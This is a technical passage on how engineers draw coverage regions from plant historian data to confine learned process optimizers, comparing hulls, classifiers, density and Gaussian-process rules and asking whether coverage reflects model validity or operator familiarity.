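# Plant historian coverage as a measure of model validity and of operator familiarity

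## Historian data, learned optimizers and the two questions about coverage

A refinery, chemical works or paper mill that runs around the clock records its operation in a database called the historian. The historian stores time-stamped measurements, setpoints, controller outputs and controller modes, often for many years. Engineers use it to plot trends, trace the causes of incidents and fit models. Some also use it to train a learned optimizer, which is software that chooses setpoints or control moves using a model or policy trained on data. Because a learned optimizer tends to become less reliable in conditions missing from the record, engineers often confine it to the recorded conditions, called the coverage region.

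Operators run the same process from the control room and take over when the optimizer stops. Engineers can check a claim about the model against process measurements, but a claim about operators' experience is harder to check because a historian holds no measurements of people. Readers may still be tempted to treat the coverage region as evidence of what the operators know as well as where the model works, because it comes from years of the plant's own operation.

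### What a historian stores

Most of the record consists of control loops. Take the liquid level at the bottom of a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by their boiling points. A sensor measures the level, a controller compares it with a target, and the controller opens or closes a valve to shrink the difference. For this one loop the historian stores four values, each with a time stamp:

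- the measurement, for example a level of 52%;
- the setpoint, which is the target, for example 50%;
- the output, which is the signal to the valve, for example 38% open;
- the mode, which is manual when the operator sets the output and automatic when the controller computes it.

George Buckbee, one of the engineers who answer questions for McMillan in *Ask the Automation Pros*, says a typical oil refinery might have 3,000 to 5,000 such loops, each updating all four values every half-second to two seconds. He adds that many plants still save only one value a minute, that compression removes more detail, and that historians often lack a flag to show whether the process was starting up, shutting down or changing product. The four values also show when a loop was in manual but not who was operating it.

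An operating state is the set of process values and control settings at one moment. The record covers the possible states unevenly. Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Data Quality Over Quantity* that companies design continuous plants to run at steady state, so a long record can consist largely of near-repeats. Ten years of data may describe a few operating states thoroughly and the rest hardly at all.

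### Who or what moves the plant

The operator and several layers of automatic control can all change a plant's state. Basic controllers, the lowest layer, keep individual measurements at their setpoints. Most use the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) rule, which computes the output from the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. Many plants add a second layer, advanced process control (APC), which is software that coordinates many basic loops, usually with a predictive model. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes a further layer that adjusts setpoints to meet economic goals. Higher layers contain far fewer controllers. *From Automation to Autonomy* (Chai, 2026) lists 3,000 basic controllers, 100 APC applications and 10 real-time optimizers for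 one global mining company with more than 30 sites in a region.

A learned optimizer can enter at either level. It may hand setpoints to the basic controllers, or it may move the valves itself.

The same trace of a column level can be produced in several ways. An operator may have made small valve adjustments all night, a PID controller may have held the level while the operator looked at something else, or APC may have moved the setpoint every few minutes with no one touching the loop. The mode value separates the first case from the other two, but only for that loop.

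### Learning a policy from a fixed record

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which software learns a policy, a rule that maps each state to a control move. Bloor and colleagues illustrate it with a process that has only two variables, temperature and concentration. In their example, high coolant flow at medium temperature has a 90% probability of lowering the temperature, and a disturbance leaves it unchanged the other 10% of the time. The software tries moves, observes their results and costs, and gradually settles on a policy with a low total cost.

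Trial and error on a working plant is expensive and can be dangerous. Offline reinforcement learning avoids it by learning a control policy from a fixed set of recorded data. Each record contains a state, the move made in that state, the state that followed, and a reward that scores the result. *HOFLON* (Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz, 2025) notes that the rule behind the recorded moves is unknown and could be any combination of manual operation and supervisory control. The learning method works the same way whoever or whatever made the moves, because it does not use that information.

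The weakness lies in how the software estimates value. Many methods learn a function Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after making move a in state s. They fit it to a target of this form:

r(s, a) + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, γ is a discount on later rewards, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over every possible next move a′, including moves that nobody made in that state. For those moves Q is an extrapolation. Some extrapolated values are too high, the maximum selects those, and no trial on the plant corrects them. Durkin and colleagues describe the result as gross overestimation, and the policy then chooses moves for rewards that do not exist. At a state that is missing from the data altogether, Q is an extrapolation for every move.

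The usual remedy is to keep the policy close to the data. Some coverage regions therefore consist of states alone, and others of states paired with control moves. Pairs are stricter because the policy can make an unfamiliar move in a familiar state.

### Learned control in the control rooms of 2026

Suppliers of control systems now sell learned control as part of their standard range. The Japanese company Yokogawa makes CENTUM, a distributed control system (DCS), which is the network of controllers and operator screens that runs a plant. According to Yokogawa's Japanese press release *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), version R7.02 includes AI functions as standard, with sales from 19 November 2026. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a machine-written news summary and so weaker evidence, describes the learned policy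 as a block that runs on the same hardware as the ordinary loops and that operators follow on their usual screens, as they would a PID loop.

The policy comes from Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), an algorithm that Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Its best-documented use is on a butadiene distillation column at the Yokkaichi plant of the Japanese chemical company ENEOS Materials. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, engineers first built a model of the plant on a simulator, where FKDPP learned a policy by itself. The team then refined the policy with site knowledge and data, while operators typed the proposed moves into the control system by hand. The software controlled the column directly only after these steps, for 35 days in early 2022 and later routinely.

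FKDPP learns on a simulator, but that simulator can itself be built from historian data. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* describes a simulator that may already exist for analysis and training, on which the algorithm needs about 30 learning trials. *Smart control, real impact*, by Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues at Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC (2025), describes a procedure in which deep learning generates the simulator from two years of process history. The policy then learns indirectly from a fixed record, and the simulator extrapolates wherever that record has gaps.

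The American company Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition in June after a live proof of concept at the petrochemical company Borouge's Ruwais site in Abu Dhabi. Honeywell says the platform makes recommendations and automated decisions and helps resolve abnormal situations on the operator's behalf. In several pilots it made predictions an average of five to ten minutes before alarm incidents. Honeywell does not say in the announcement what the AI models learn from. According to Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release*, one software agent applies machine learning to historical data to find process anomalies, while another follows fixed rules. Operations Assistant, a feature of the platform that Honeywell (2026) launched separately in March, also merges historical data with live data. The platform therefore uses historical data at least to detect trouble. It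 is unclear whether a learned model also picks the control moves, so Experion Cognition may or may not be a learned optimizer in the sense used here.

Both companies are targeting work that experienced people have been doing. Chai says that processes operators can only control manually are excellent candidates for FKDPP. Honeywell expects its agents to help plants cope as long-serving operators retire, and to let less experienced operators run a plant with knowledge comparable to a veteran's.

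### Is the model accurate here, and does the crew know this state?

A model is valid at a state if its predictions there are accurate enough for the decision that depends on them. Engineers can test this by comparing predictions with measurements held out of the training data. The same error, such as two percentage points in a column level, may be harmless for one decision and ruinous for another.

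Operator familiarity is the present crew's ability to recognise a state, predict how it will develop, and control it by hand. The Yokkaichi column, for example, is heated partly by waste heat, with steam making up the shortfall, and changes in the weather disturb it. Recognising a state there would mean seeing from the screens that the level is falling because the weather has turned cold, rather than because a sensor has drifted. Prediction would mean judging how far the level will fall in the next half-hour if nobody intervenes. Control by hand would mean moving the two waste-heat valves so that the level recovers without spoiling the product. An operator can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, someone who has studied a start-up procedure may recognise every stage of it but never have touched the valves.

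Operator familiarity matters most when a fault or a person shuts the optimizer off. Members of the Yokkaichi production team told Yokogawa that, if things went wrong, "we can simply stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation." Before FKDPP, though, normal operation meant adjusting those two valves by hand, because the team had tried and failed to automate them with the DCS and APC. The fallback on that column therefore depended on the operator's skill at the time. The plant has separate safety instrumentation to guard against accidents, but an operator who didn't know what to do could still lose product or have to shut the unit down.

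Deciding when to stop the optimizer takes familiarity too. During the 35-day run, operators telephoned a member of the team several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The interviews give evidence that operators later grew comfortable with the optimizer's moves, but not that they could take over in the middle of them. Honeywell's promise to less experienced operators has a similar gap. Control Global's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user’s elbow* describes the platform as letting them act as if a 30-year veteran were beside them, but this benefit lasts only while the software is running and correct.

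Model validity and operator familiarity do not always go together. A model may accurately predict a state that the present crew has never handled. The reverse can happen after a change to the plant. Russ Rhinehart, another contributor to McMillan's column, warns that old data may be irrelevant once someone has rerouted piping, regenerated a catalyst or cleaned a fouled heat exchanger. A crew that has run the altered plant for some months may know it well while a model fitted to the old data makes wrong predictions, even at states inside the coverage region.

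### From coverage to familiarity in four premises

We have to accept four premises to conclude that the present crew is familiar with a state because the state lies inside the coverage region.

1. *Presence*: a crew was present at every recorded state.
2. *Experience*: being present gave that crew experience of the state.
3. *Carry-over*: experience in some states carries over to the states between them.
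4. *Retention*: the experience is still in the control room today.

Carry-over is needed because most coverage regions include more than the recorded points. One common choice is the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all the data points, which includes any empty space between them. A state in that empty space counts as covered although the plant has never been there. The experience premise is also demanding, because it requires operators' experience to have taught them to recognise, predict and control the plant's behaviour, and being in the control room may teach them only part of that.

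Of these, the model needs only its own version of carry-over, since it also has to be accurate between the recorded points. A measurement is equally useful for training whether a crew was working the valves or the control room was empty, and it remains useful after an operator retires. Good evidence that coverage tracks model accuracy therefore gives little support to the claim about operator familiarity.

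Each premise can fail while the other three hold. If a unit ran unattended overnight, presence fails for those hours. If a crew sat in front of a column for a year while the controllers made all the adjustments, experience is in doubt. Carry-over fails if operators have run a reactor by hand at low and high load but it behaves differently in the middle. The remaining premise fails if a crew handled every state in the record, gaps included, but has since left the company. Within a single plant, all four premises can hold at normal load and none during a start-up.

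## How a coverage region is drawn from historian data

Before the optimizer runs, engineers must turn the archive into data points and choose a rule for how close to those points a state must lie to count as covered. These choices determine whether the gaps between recorded states are covered.

### From archived values to data points

Historians usually store only some of the values they receive. *Exception, Compression, and their Impacts on PI System Performance* (Bregenzer, 2023) describes two filters in the PI System, a historian from the software company AVEVA. The exception filter runs before the data reach the archive and passes on a new value only if it differs from the last one sent by more than a set amount, or a set time has passed. Bregenzer's sample settings for a temperature are a reading every 10 seconds, a limit of 0.5 °C and a maximum wait of 600 seconds.

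The compression filter then stores only the values needed to redraw the signal as a series of straight lines. *The impact of compression on data-driven process analyses* (Thornhill, Choudhury and Shah, 2004) describes and tests a common method, the swinging-door algorithm. Suppose the last stored temperature is 350 °C and the tolerance is 1 °C.

1. The algorithm places two pivots at the time of the stored value, one at 351 °C and one at 349 °C.
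2. From each pivot it draws a line, or door, so that the two doors enclose every value since the stored one.
3. A new value may push a door further open, and the doors never close again.
4. Once the doors have opened wider than parallel, one straight line can no longer stand for all the values. The algorithm stores the value just before the newest one and starts again from there.

With compression, a historian stores hardly any values for a steady signal. In Bregenzer's example, the system reads an on/off status once a second. Over 48 hours, the archive holds 172,800 values without compression and 15 with minimal compression.

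Counting stored values gives a misleading measure of coverage because the historian stores more values when a signal is changing than when it is steady. Suppose a flow holds steady for 48 hours and leaves 15 values, then swings irregularly for one hour and leaves 360. That hour makes up 2% of the time but 96% of the values, so a raw count would make the swings look like the plant's normal state.

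Engineers can correct for this by weighting each stored value by the time it represents. Or they can resample, which means reading values at fixed intervals, such as once a minute, from the reconstructed signal, so that every data point represents the same length of time. Resampling also aligns signals that were stored at different times, so that each operating state combines the feed rate, pressure and level at the same moment. A controller mode cannot be interpolated like a measurement, because nothing lies between manual and automatic, so its last stored value has to hold until the next one.

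Compression also alters the values themselves. Thornhill and colleagues took three uncompressed flow records from BP, each nearly three hours long with a value every 10 seconds, and compressed them by different factors, where the factor is the ratio of original to compressed storage. Compression reduced the variance and shifted the mean by a small percentage of the standard deviation. At a factor of 10, the reconstructed signal missed some swings of a flow that oscillated about every 20 samples. Above a factor of 3, two records that had tested as linear tested as nonlinear. The team proposed using data for this kind of analysis only up to a factor of 3, and even then with caution. In an archive from Celanese Canada, only five of 21 signals were within that limit, and the highest factor was 93.8.

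Bregenzer treats the same figure, 3:1, as a suggested *minimum*. The two recommendations have different purposes. In Bregenzer's refinery example, filtering never moved a value by more than the instrument's own precision, but a record that accurate can still be poor data for a model of fast dynamics. Such small shifts will rarely move a state into or out of a coverage region, so time-weighting probably matters more. The region's edge is less certain than its centre because brief excursions often set the edge, and Thornhill and colleagues warn that compression can distort the size of a brief event.

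Engineers who receive a data set without its compression settings can estimate the compression factor by counting the bends in the redrawn signal. The signal bends only where two straight lines meet at a stored value, and its second differences are zero everywhere else. The resampling interval has to match the original one. If five of 120 ten-second values are stored, the true factor is 24, but on a one-minute grid, which has only 20 values, it appears to be 4.

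### An imaginary column

The rules are easier to compare on one example. Take an imaginary distillation column, plotted by feed rate and pressure. Its record forms three tight clusters around an empty middle:

- **A**, normal rate: 12,000 hours near 100 tonnes an hour and 5 bar.
- **B**, winter turndown, a period at reduced rate: 300 hours near 60 tonnes an hour and 3 bar.
- **C**, an old high-rate campaign: 4,000 hours near 140 tonnes an hour and 4 bar.
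- **D**, the middle: no hours, at 100 tonnes an hour and 4 bar.

Each cluster is 10 tonnes an hour wide and 0.4 bar high. The example leaves out the few hours the column spent moving between clusters. The 16,300 hours become 978,000 data points on a one-minute grid.

The variables need a common scale before anyone measures a distance. Feed rate varies by 90 tonnes an hour and pressure by only 2.4 bar, so in raw units a large pressure change would hardly affect the distance. *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization* (Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues, 2022) scales every variable to run from 0 to 1, and the distances below use that scale.

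### Boxes and convex hulls

The simplest region is a box, which contains every state where each variable lies between its recorded minimum and maximum. For the column, that means 55 to 145 tonnes an hour and 2.8 to 5.2 bar. The box includes 60 tonnes an hour at 5 bar, which combines B's feed rate with A's pressure, although the column has never run there. Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020) note in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models* that most earlier work used boxes and that industrial data do not usually fill one.

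A convex hull cuts off such corners. Zhu and Burer (2024), in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, credit Courrieu with first using it, in 1994, to keep a neural network near its training data. A state x lies in the hull if it is a weighted average of the N recorded states:

x = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λ_N x_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_N = 1

Testing whether a point is in the hull is a linear program, a problem in which every condition is linear in the unknowns. Here the unknowns are the weights λᵢ, and a solver either finds weights that work or proves that none exist. For D, a weight of one-third on each of the centres of A, B and C works, because the feed rates average (100 + 60 + 140)/3 = 100 tonnes an hour and the pressures average (5 + 3 + 4)/3 = 4 bar. The hull therefore includes all four places, even though D has no data.

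This test avoids calculating the hull's faces, which takes exponentially more computation as the number of variables grows, but it needs one weight per record, or 978,000 for the column. *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (2021) describes a way to reduce the computation, in which the solver starts with a few records and adds corner points of the hull only while they improve the solution.

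To exclude empty space inside the hull, the same work proposes sorting the data into clusters, drawing a hull around each, and requiring the state to lie in one of them. This excludes D and keeps A, B and C. It still treats B's 300 hours the same as A's 12,000, because a hull doesn't account for how long the plant stayed anywhere, and a single stray minute can extend it as far as a whole year can.

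Zhu and Burer tighten the hull differently. Their extended hull includes outcomes as well as states, so one set of weights must reproduce both the candidate state and the model's prediction for it. Suppose the optimizer is maximising product purity, and the column recorded 97% at A, 96% at B and 95% at C. If the model predicts 99% at D, the rule rejects the prediction because no weighted average of the records reaches 99%. If the model predicts 96%, the rule accepts it. The extended hull therefore excludes implausibly good predictions, but it can still admit a state in which the plant has never operated.

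### Hulls in many dimensions

The convex hull covers too much when there are two variables, but with dozens it tends to exclude nearly every new point. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) starts from a theorem about N points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point from the same ball falls inside the hull of the existing points tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is below it. The number of points required therefore roughly doubles with every two variables added. At d = 100 the formula gives about 11 trillion points, or some 21 million years of one-minute records. Plant data do not fill a ball evenly and the theorem describes a limit, so the figure shows only how fast the requirement grows.

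Their experiments on real data followed the same pattern. The team took 50,000 images of handwritten digits, reduced each to a few coordinates by random projection, and checked how many of 10,000 new images fell inside the hull. With 10 coordinates, 83% did, but this dropped to 12% with 20 coordinates and almost none with 30. The new images were ordinary digits, so a hull test would have rejected normal cases.

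Physical laws relate plant measurements to one another, but only linear relations reduce the dimension that matters here, which is that of the smallest flat space containing all the data. If distillate flow plus bottoms flow always equals feed flow, the third measurement adds no dimension. Vapour pressure does add one to temperature, because the relation between them is curved. In one of the team's tests, data that lay along a single bent path still needed exponentially more points as the path turned through more dimensions. Measurement noise also keeps balances from holding exactly in the data, so a new state can fall just outside a very thin hull.

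Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes part of this. In the last hidden layer of typical networks, most test samples do lie inside the hull of the training data. He also found that closeness to the training data predicted accuracy better than hull membership did, which is a reason to prefer rules based on distance.

A milder response is to enlarge the hull. *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* admits any state within a distance ε of the hull, so normal states just outside it are no longer excluded. The engineer has to choose ε, and D is still inside the enlarged hull.

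### Choosing between a hull and a classifier

Schweidtmann and colleagues regard hull membership as necessary but not sufficient for a model's validity, because a hull includes the holes and gaps in the data. They therefore use persistent homology to examine the shape of the data before choosing a rule.

The method links any two data points within a distance ε of each other and fills in any group of points that are all linked to one another. At small ε, every point is a separate piece. As ε grows, the pieces merge, and a ring of points may enclose a hole that later closes. In the team's ten-point illustration, ten pieces become five, then one piece with a hole, and finally one piece without a hole. Pieces and holes that last over a wide range of ε probably belong to the data, while short-lived ones reflect the spacing of individual points.

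The team fits a one-class classifier if the check finds separate clusters or holes, and uses a convex hull otherwise. The column's points would merge into three clusters at a small ε and stay that way until ε was large enough to bridge the gaps, so the team would use the classifier. Records of the column moving from A to C could complicate this, since even a thin trail of points links the clusters at a smaller ε.

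The classifier in question is a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which learns a boundary from examples of one kind only. It admits a state if

Σ αⱼ exp(−γ ‖x − xⱼ‖²) ≥ ρ

The sum runs over the support vectors, which are the recorded points on or outside the boundary. Each contributes a bump that fades with distance, at a rate set by γ. Training sets the weights αⱼ and the threshold ρ, but the engineer chooses γ. If the bumps are narrow, the region breaks up into islands around A, B and C, and as they widen, the islands merge and the region takes in D. Schweidtmann and colleagues say that choosing γ automatically is difficult, so whether the region includes D may depend on a value that nobody has examined closely.

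Another setting, ν, is an upper limit on the share of training points that the boundary may leave outside. It protects the region from outliers but can also exclude rare operating conditions. B, the winter turndown, accounts for 1.8% of the column's hours, so even a ν of 2% would allow the SVM to exclude all of it.

Shi and colleagues propose an isolation forest instead. It consists of many decision trees, each of which receives a random sample of the data and splits it with random questions such as "is the feed rate at most 87 tonnes an hour?" A point in a dense region needs many splits before it stands alone, and an isolated point needs few. Their rule admits a state only if

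depthₜ(x) > d for every tree t

where depthₜ(x) is the number of splits on the state's path through tree t and d is a threshold. The usual isolation forest averages over the trees, so this version is stricter, as Zhu and Burer point out. D will tend to end up at a shallow depth. B is at risk too, since a tree that receives 256 of the column's points would hold only about five from the turndown.

### Distance and density

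A more direct rule measures how far a state is from its nearest records. Chan, Evripidou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*, average the distance to the ten nearest:

d₁₀(x) = (1/10) Σ ‖x − x₍ⱼ₎‖, summed over the ten records nearest to x

They scale the variables by their spread, calculate d₁₀ for runs held out of training, and take the 99th percentile as the cut-off. A state with a larger d₁₀ counts as outside the data. They use the cut-off only to judge where their controllers go, but it would also work as a constraint.

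The rule would admit A, B and C and reject D. However, it requires only ten close records, and in a time series those can all come from a single visit. With one-minute records, ten minutes at a state may be enough. Chan and colleagues used half-hourly records, so ten records represent five hours. Engineers who change the interval between records therefore need to check the rule again.

A density threshold makes the required amount of data explicit. In its plainest form it adds up the time spent nearby:

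T(x) = Σ Δtᵢ, summed over all records with ‖x − xᵢ‖ ≤ r

Here Δtᵢ is how long record i stands and r is a chosen radius. In this example r is 0.25 on the scaled axes, large enough to take in a whole cluster from any point inside it but too small to reach any cluster from D. With a threshold of 500 hours, the rule admits A (12,000 hours) and C (4,000) and rejects B (300) and D (none). Without time-weighting, B could look better known than A. If changeable winter weather left 60 stored values an hour at B and calm running left one an hour at A, B would have 18,000 values and A would have 12,000.

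The smooth version of the same idea is the Parzen density:

f(x) = (1/N) Σ (2πh²)^(−m/2) exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²)

where m is the number of variables and the bandwidth h does the work of the radius. Because f is divided by N, it measures a share of the record. Every further year at A lowers the density at B, although the plant has lost none of its winter data. A threshold in hours avoids that.

Shi and colleagues also test a limit on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a state is from the average of all the data, allowing for spread and correlation:

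M²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the mean and S the covariance matrix. The region is an ellipse, which is recommended where the data roughly follow a normal distribution. The column's data do not, and their mean is about 109 tonnes an hour and 4.7 bar, where the column has never run. M² is about 6 at D and above 50 at B, so any ellipse large enough to include the winter turndown also includes the empty middle.

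### Scores from learned models

Some rules use a neural network or a statistical model to score how unfamiliar a state is. An autoencoder squeezes its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. It learns to do this well for data like its training data, so a large reconstruction error is a sign of something new. The HOFLON controller of Durkin and colleagues uses the score

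φ(s, a) = ‖z − D(E(z))‖²

where z is the scaled combination of state s and control move a, E is the encoder and D the decoder. (This D has nothing to do with the column.) In the version for a polymerisation reactor, nine inputs pass through a bottleneck of four numbers.

A low reconstruction error does not prove that data lie nearby. A network that has learned a smooth surface through A, B and C may reconstruct points between them quite well. Chan and colleagues note that the error need not rise steadily with distance from the training data and is not a direct measure of density.

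They replace the autoencoder with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a standard deviation along with each prediction. In the exact form of the model, the variance is

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σₙ² I)⁻¹ k(x)

The kernel k measures how closely the outputs at two points should agree. The vector k(x) holds the kernel's values between x and each record, K holds its values between all pairs of records, and σₙ² is the noise variance. The first term is the uncertainty without data, and the second is the amount by which the data reduce it. Chan and colleagues approximate this calculation with 500 representative points instead of about 20,000 records. The standard deviation of the predicted return was typically 4.3 units on runs held out of training and approached 481 far from the data.

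A limit on σ gives a coverage region whose shape depends on which quantity the model predicts. The fitted kernel can have a long length scale along a variable that hardly affects that quantity, so σ stays small even where there are no records. If pressure had little effect on purity, for example, σ could be small at D because of A alone, which has the same feed rate. That may be justified for purity, but there are still no records at D.

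### Hard constraints and penalties

Engineers can put almost any of these scores into the optimizer as either a hard constraint or a penalty. A hard constraint forbids every state beyond a threshold, whatever the expected gain. A penalty is subtracted from the objective, so the optimizer will still leave the familiar region if the predicted gain exceeds the penalty.

An early example from process control is a density penalty that Lee and Lee, in *Empirical Model Based Control of Nonlinear Processes using Approximate Dynamic Programming*, tested on a simulated reactor in 2004. Wherever 1/f(x) exceeds a threshold ρ, it adds the cost

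c · [(1/f(x) − ρ) / ρ]²

and elsewhere it adds nothing. The optimizer is free to move within dense data and faces a steeply rising cost as the data thin out. Lee and Lee chose the constant c so that the cost reached a set high value three bandwidths from the data.

How far a penalty restrains the optimizer depends on its weight relative to everything else in the objective. HOFLON chooses the move a that maximises

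Q(s, a) − λ₁ φ(s, a) − λ₂ ‖a − a₋₁‖²

where Q is the predicted return and the last term discourages large changes from the previous move, a₋₁. Chan and colleagues examined these terms at one moment of a reactor start-up. Across the possible moves, the predicted return varied by 247 units and the autoencoder penalty by 0.024. At that weight the penalty could only settle near-ties, although removing it did make some simulated start-ups fail. Their Gaussian-process version maximises μ − κσ in place of the first two terms, where μ is the predicted return. Its penalty is already in units of return, so κ is simply the number of standard deviations to subtract. At κ = 3, a well-calibrated model would give a 99.87% probability that the true expected return at a given point is above the reduced value. The optimizer compares hundreds of candidates and picks the highest, however, so that probability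 does not carry over to the move it selects.

Adding a threshold can turn a penalty into a constraint. Shi and colleagues did this with a penalty based on principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which data vary most. The original penalty increases with a state's distance from the flat surface those directions span, and their constraint limits that distance. Neither restricts movement along the surface, so a state far beyond all the records can incur little penalty and satisfy the constraint if its variables keep their usual correlations.

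A hard constraint gives the coverage region a definite boundary, which an engineer can plot and compare with shift records to judge operators' experience. If the optimizer uses a penalty instead, someone has to pick a cut-off to serve as the boundary, and the optimizer may have been running beyond it.

### Limits on states and limits on pairs

The regions drawn so far for the column are sets of states, which suits a learned optimizer that only chooses setpoints. An optimizer that moves valves directly needs the stricter limit on state-action pairs.

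Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, developed such a limit for reinforcement learning. They showed that standard algorithms could do much worse than the controller that produced their training data, even when the data set was large and varied. Their method, batch-constrained Q-learning, trains a second model to generate moves like those recorded in the current state. It adjusts these candidates slightly and picks the one with the highest estimated value. Moves unlike anything in the data are never candidates, so overestimating their value doesn't affect the choice.

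Recorded pairs of state and control move can be much scarcer than recorded states. The reactor data that Chan and colleagues used come from 100 simulated start-ups under automatic control. The controller was allowed to set the coolant anywhere from 280 to 400 K, but in all 100 runs it stayed between 340.1 and 344.4 K, less than 4% of that range. Setting it to 360 K would be a new move in any state, however often the reactor had been in that state. Each control move also adds a dimension to the data, which makes hulls less reliable and spreads the same hours more thinly. Even A's 12,000 hours may contain very few large changes in feed rate.

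A limit on pairs does not guarantee that the plant stays among recorded states, because a disturbance can push it out. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore want the policy to favour moves that lead back to familiar data as well as moves that resemble the data. If a pressure upset carried the column to D, the data would contain no move to resemble. A hard constraint would then leave the optimizer with no permitted move, and the basic controllers or an operator would have to take over.

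## How well coverage marks where the model is accurate

Engineers confine a learned optimizer to the coverage region because they expect its model to be accurate there and unreliable elsewhere. Simulations, benchmark tests and a few deployments support this as a rule of thumb, since unconstrained optimizers often fail. But coverage is an imperfect sign even of model validity, because models have also worked well outside their data and been badly wrong in the middle of it.

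### Why optimizers find the model's errors

If each of five possible moves in a state would earn a return of 100, a model might estimate the returns as 90, 97, 100, 103 and 110. These estimates are right on average, but the optimizer picks the move with the highest estimate, which is 10 too high. This error tends to grow as the optimizer compares more moves.

Training then passes the error from state to state, because the target for Q at one state (the Bellman target) includes the discounted maximum of Q at the next state. With a discount γ of 0.9, a value that is 10 too high at the next state makes the target 9 too high at the current state. Q learns this inflated target, which then enters the target for the previous state. If every state has a move that the model overrates by a further 10, the bias B for a typical move settles where B = 0.9 × (B + 10), which gives B = 90. The model then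 predicts 190 for a typical move worth 100.

The HOFLON controller of Durkin and colleagues prevents errors in predicted returns from building up from state to state. It fits its critic, the model that predicts returns, to the sum of the discounted rewards that followed each recorded step in the same run, so no predicted value enters the target. The critic estimates the return from making one move and then carrying on as the recorded runs did. However, HOFLON still searches at every control step for the move with the highest predicted return, so it can choose a move because the critic overestimates that move's return.

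### Reactor start-ups with and without a limit

Durkin and colleagues tested HOFLON on a simulated reactor that makes a polymer. An initiator starts the reaction, which gives off heat and goes faster as the reactor gets hotter, so the temperature can run away. The controller has 100 hours to raise the polymer concentration from zero to 100 kg per cubic metre while holding the temperature at 350 K. Every half-hour it sets the initiator feed and the coolant temperature. The training data were the 100 simulated start-ups from the previous section, 20,000 steps in all, with the controllers' tuning varied from run to run.

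In 100 test runs, HOFLON earned a mean reward of 13,044, against 10,135 for the controllers that had produced the data. Implicit Q-learning, an established method that never evaluates a move outside the data, earned 10,583. The team attributes its lower reward to passing up slightly unfamiliar combinations of moves that the critic rates more highly. If so, staying strictly within the data reduced the reward it could earn.

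HOFLON had its autoencoder penalty in all of these runs, so the runs do not show how much the penalty mattered. Chan and colleagues removed it and also tried Gaussian-process critics, which subtract κ standard deviations from each predicted return. They trained five critics for each version and ran each critic with three sequences of measurement noise, for 15 runs per version. A run failed if its total reward was below 6,000, as it was in four of the 100 recorded start-ups. The team counted a step as outside the data if it was too far from its ten nearest records.

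| Critic and limit | Failed runs | Lowest reward | Steps outside the data, first 20 hours | Steps outside the data, after 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, no penalty | 4 of 15 | −2,782 | 45% | 0% |
| Decision trees, autoencoder penalty as published | 0 of 15 | 12,411 | 35% | 0% |
| Decision trees, penalty × 10,000 | 0 of 15 | 13,013 | 22% | 0% |
| Matérn Gaussian process, κ = 0 | 13 of 15 | −261,752 | 80% | 100% |
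| Matérn Gaussian process, κ = 3 | 0 of 15 | 13,398 | 7.5% | 0% |
| Squared-exponential Gaussian process, κ = 0 | 15 of 15 | 3,703 | 80% | 100% |
| Squared-exponential Gaussian process, κ = 3 | 0 of 15 | 13,327 | 48% | 0.6% |

The shares of steps are medians over the runs. Matérn and squared-exponential are two kernels, and the second assumes a smoother function.

In the four failures without the penalty, the polymer concentration overshot to 114–163 kg per cubic metre and the temperature peaked at 367–375 K. The failures came from two of the five critics, one of which failed with all three noise sequences and the other with one. The usual accuracy test would not have singled these two out, because all five critics explained 99.26% to 99.27% of the variation in returns on held-out steps. The test drew those steps at random from the same start-ups as the training data, so it could not measure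 accuracy in the unfamiliar states the controller later visited.

The Matérn failures were much more severe. A Gaussian process predicts the average return in the training set for inputs far from its data. At κ = 0 there is no penalty for unfamiliarity, so the controller favors an unfamiliar move wherever the predicted returns of familiar moves are below that average. After a median of 10 hours, the controller set the coolant to its upper limit of 400 K, at least 55 K hotter than in any recorded run. The reactor went into thermal runaway and reached 553 to 568 K. With the same type of critic at κ = 3, the temperature never exceeded 355.7 K.

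These results are good evidence that a learned controller needs some protection against its critic's errors, but weaker evidence that staying inside the data provides that protection.

### Success outside the data and error inside them

HOFLON completed all 15 runs with its published penalty, although 35% of its early steps were outside the data. The Matérn critics give a clearer comparison because Chan and colleagues ran them at several values of κ. As κ rose from 0.5 to 3, the share of early steps outside the data fell from 42% to 7.5%. None of the 60 runs failed, and the median reward stayed between 13,464 and 13,523, so on this reactor a controller that often left the data did as well as one that rarely did.

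The published penalty was also too weak to confine the controller, since it could only decide between moves with nearly equal predicted returns. Decision trees create such ties because they predict the same return for whole blocks of similar moves. Within a block, the penalty favours the move that the autoencoder reconstructs best. Multiplying the penalty by 10,000 put it on the same scale as the critic. Again no run failed, and the highest temperature fell from 363.6 to 356.8 K.

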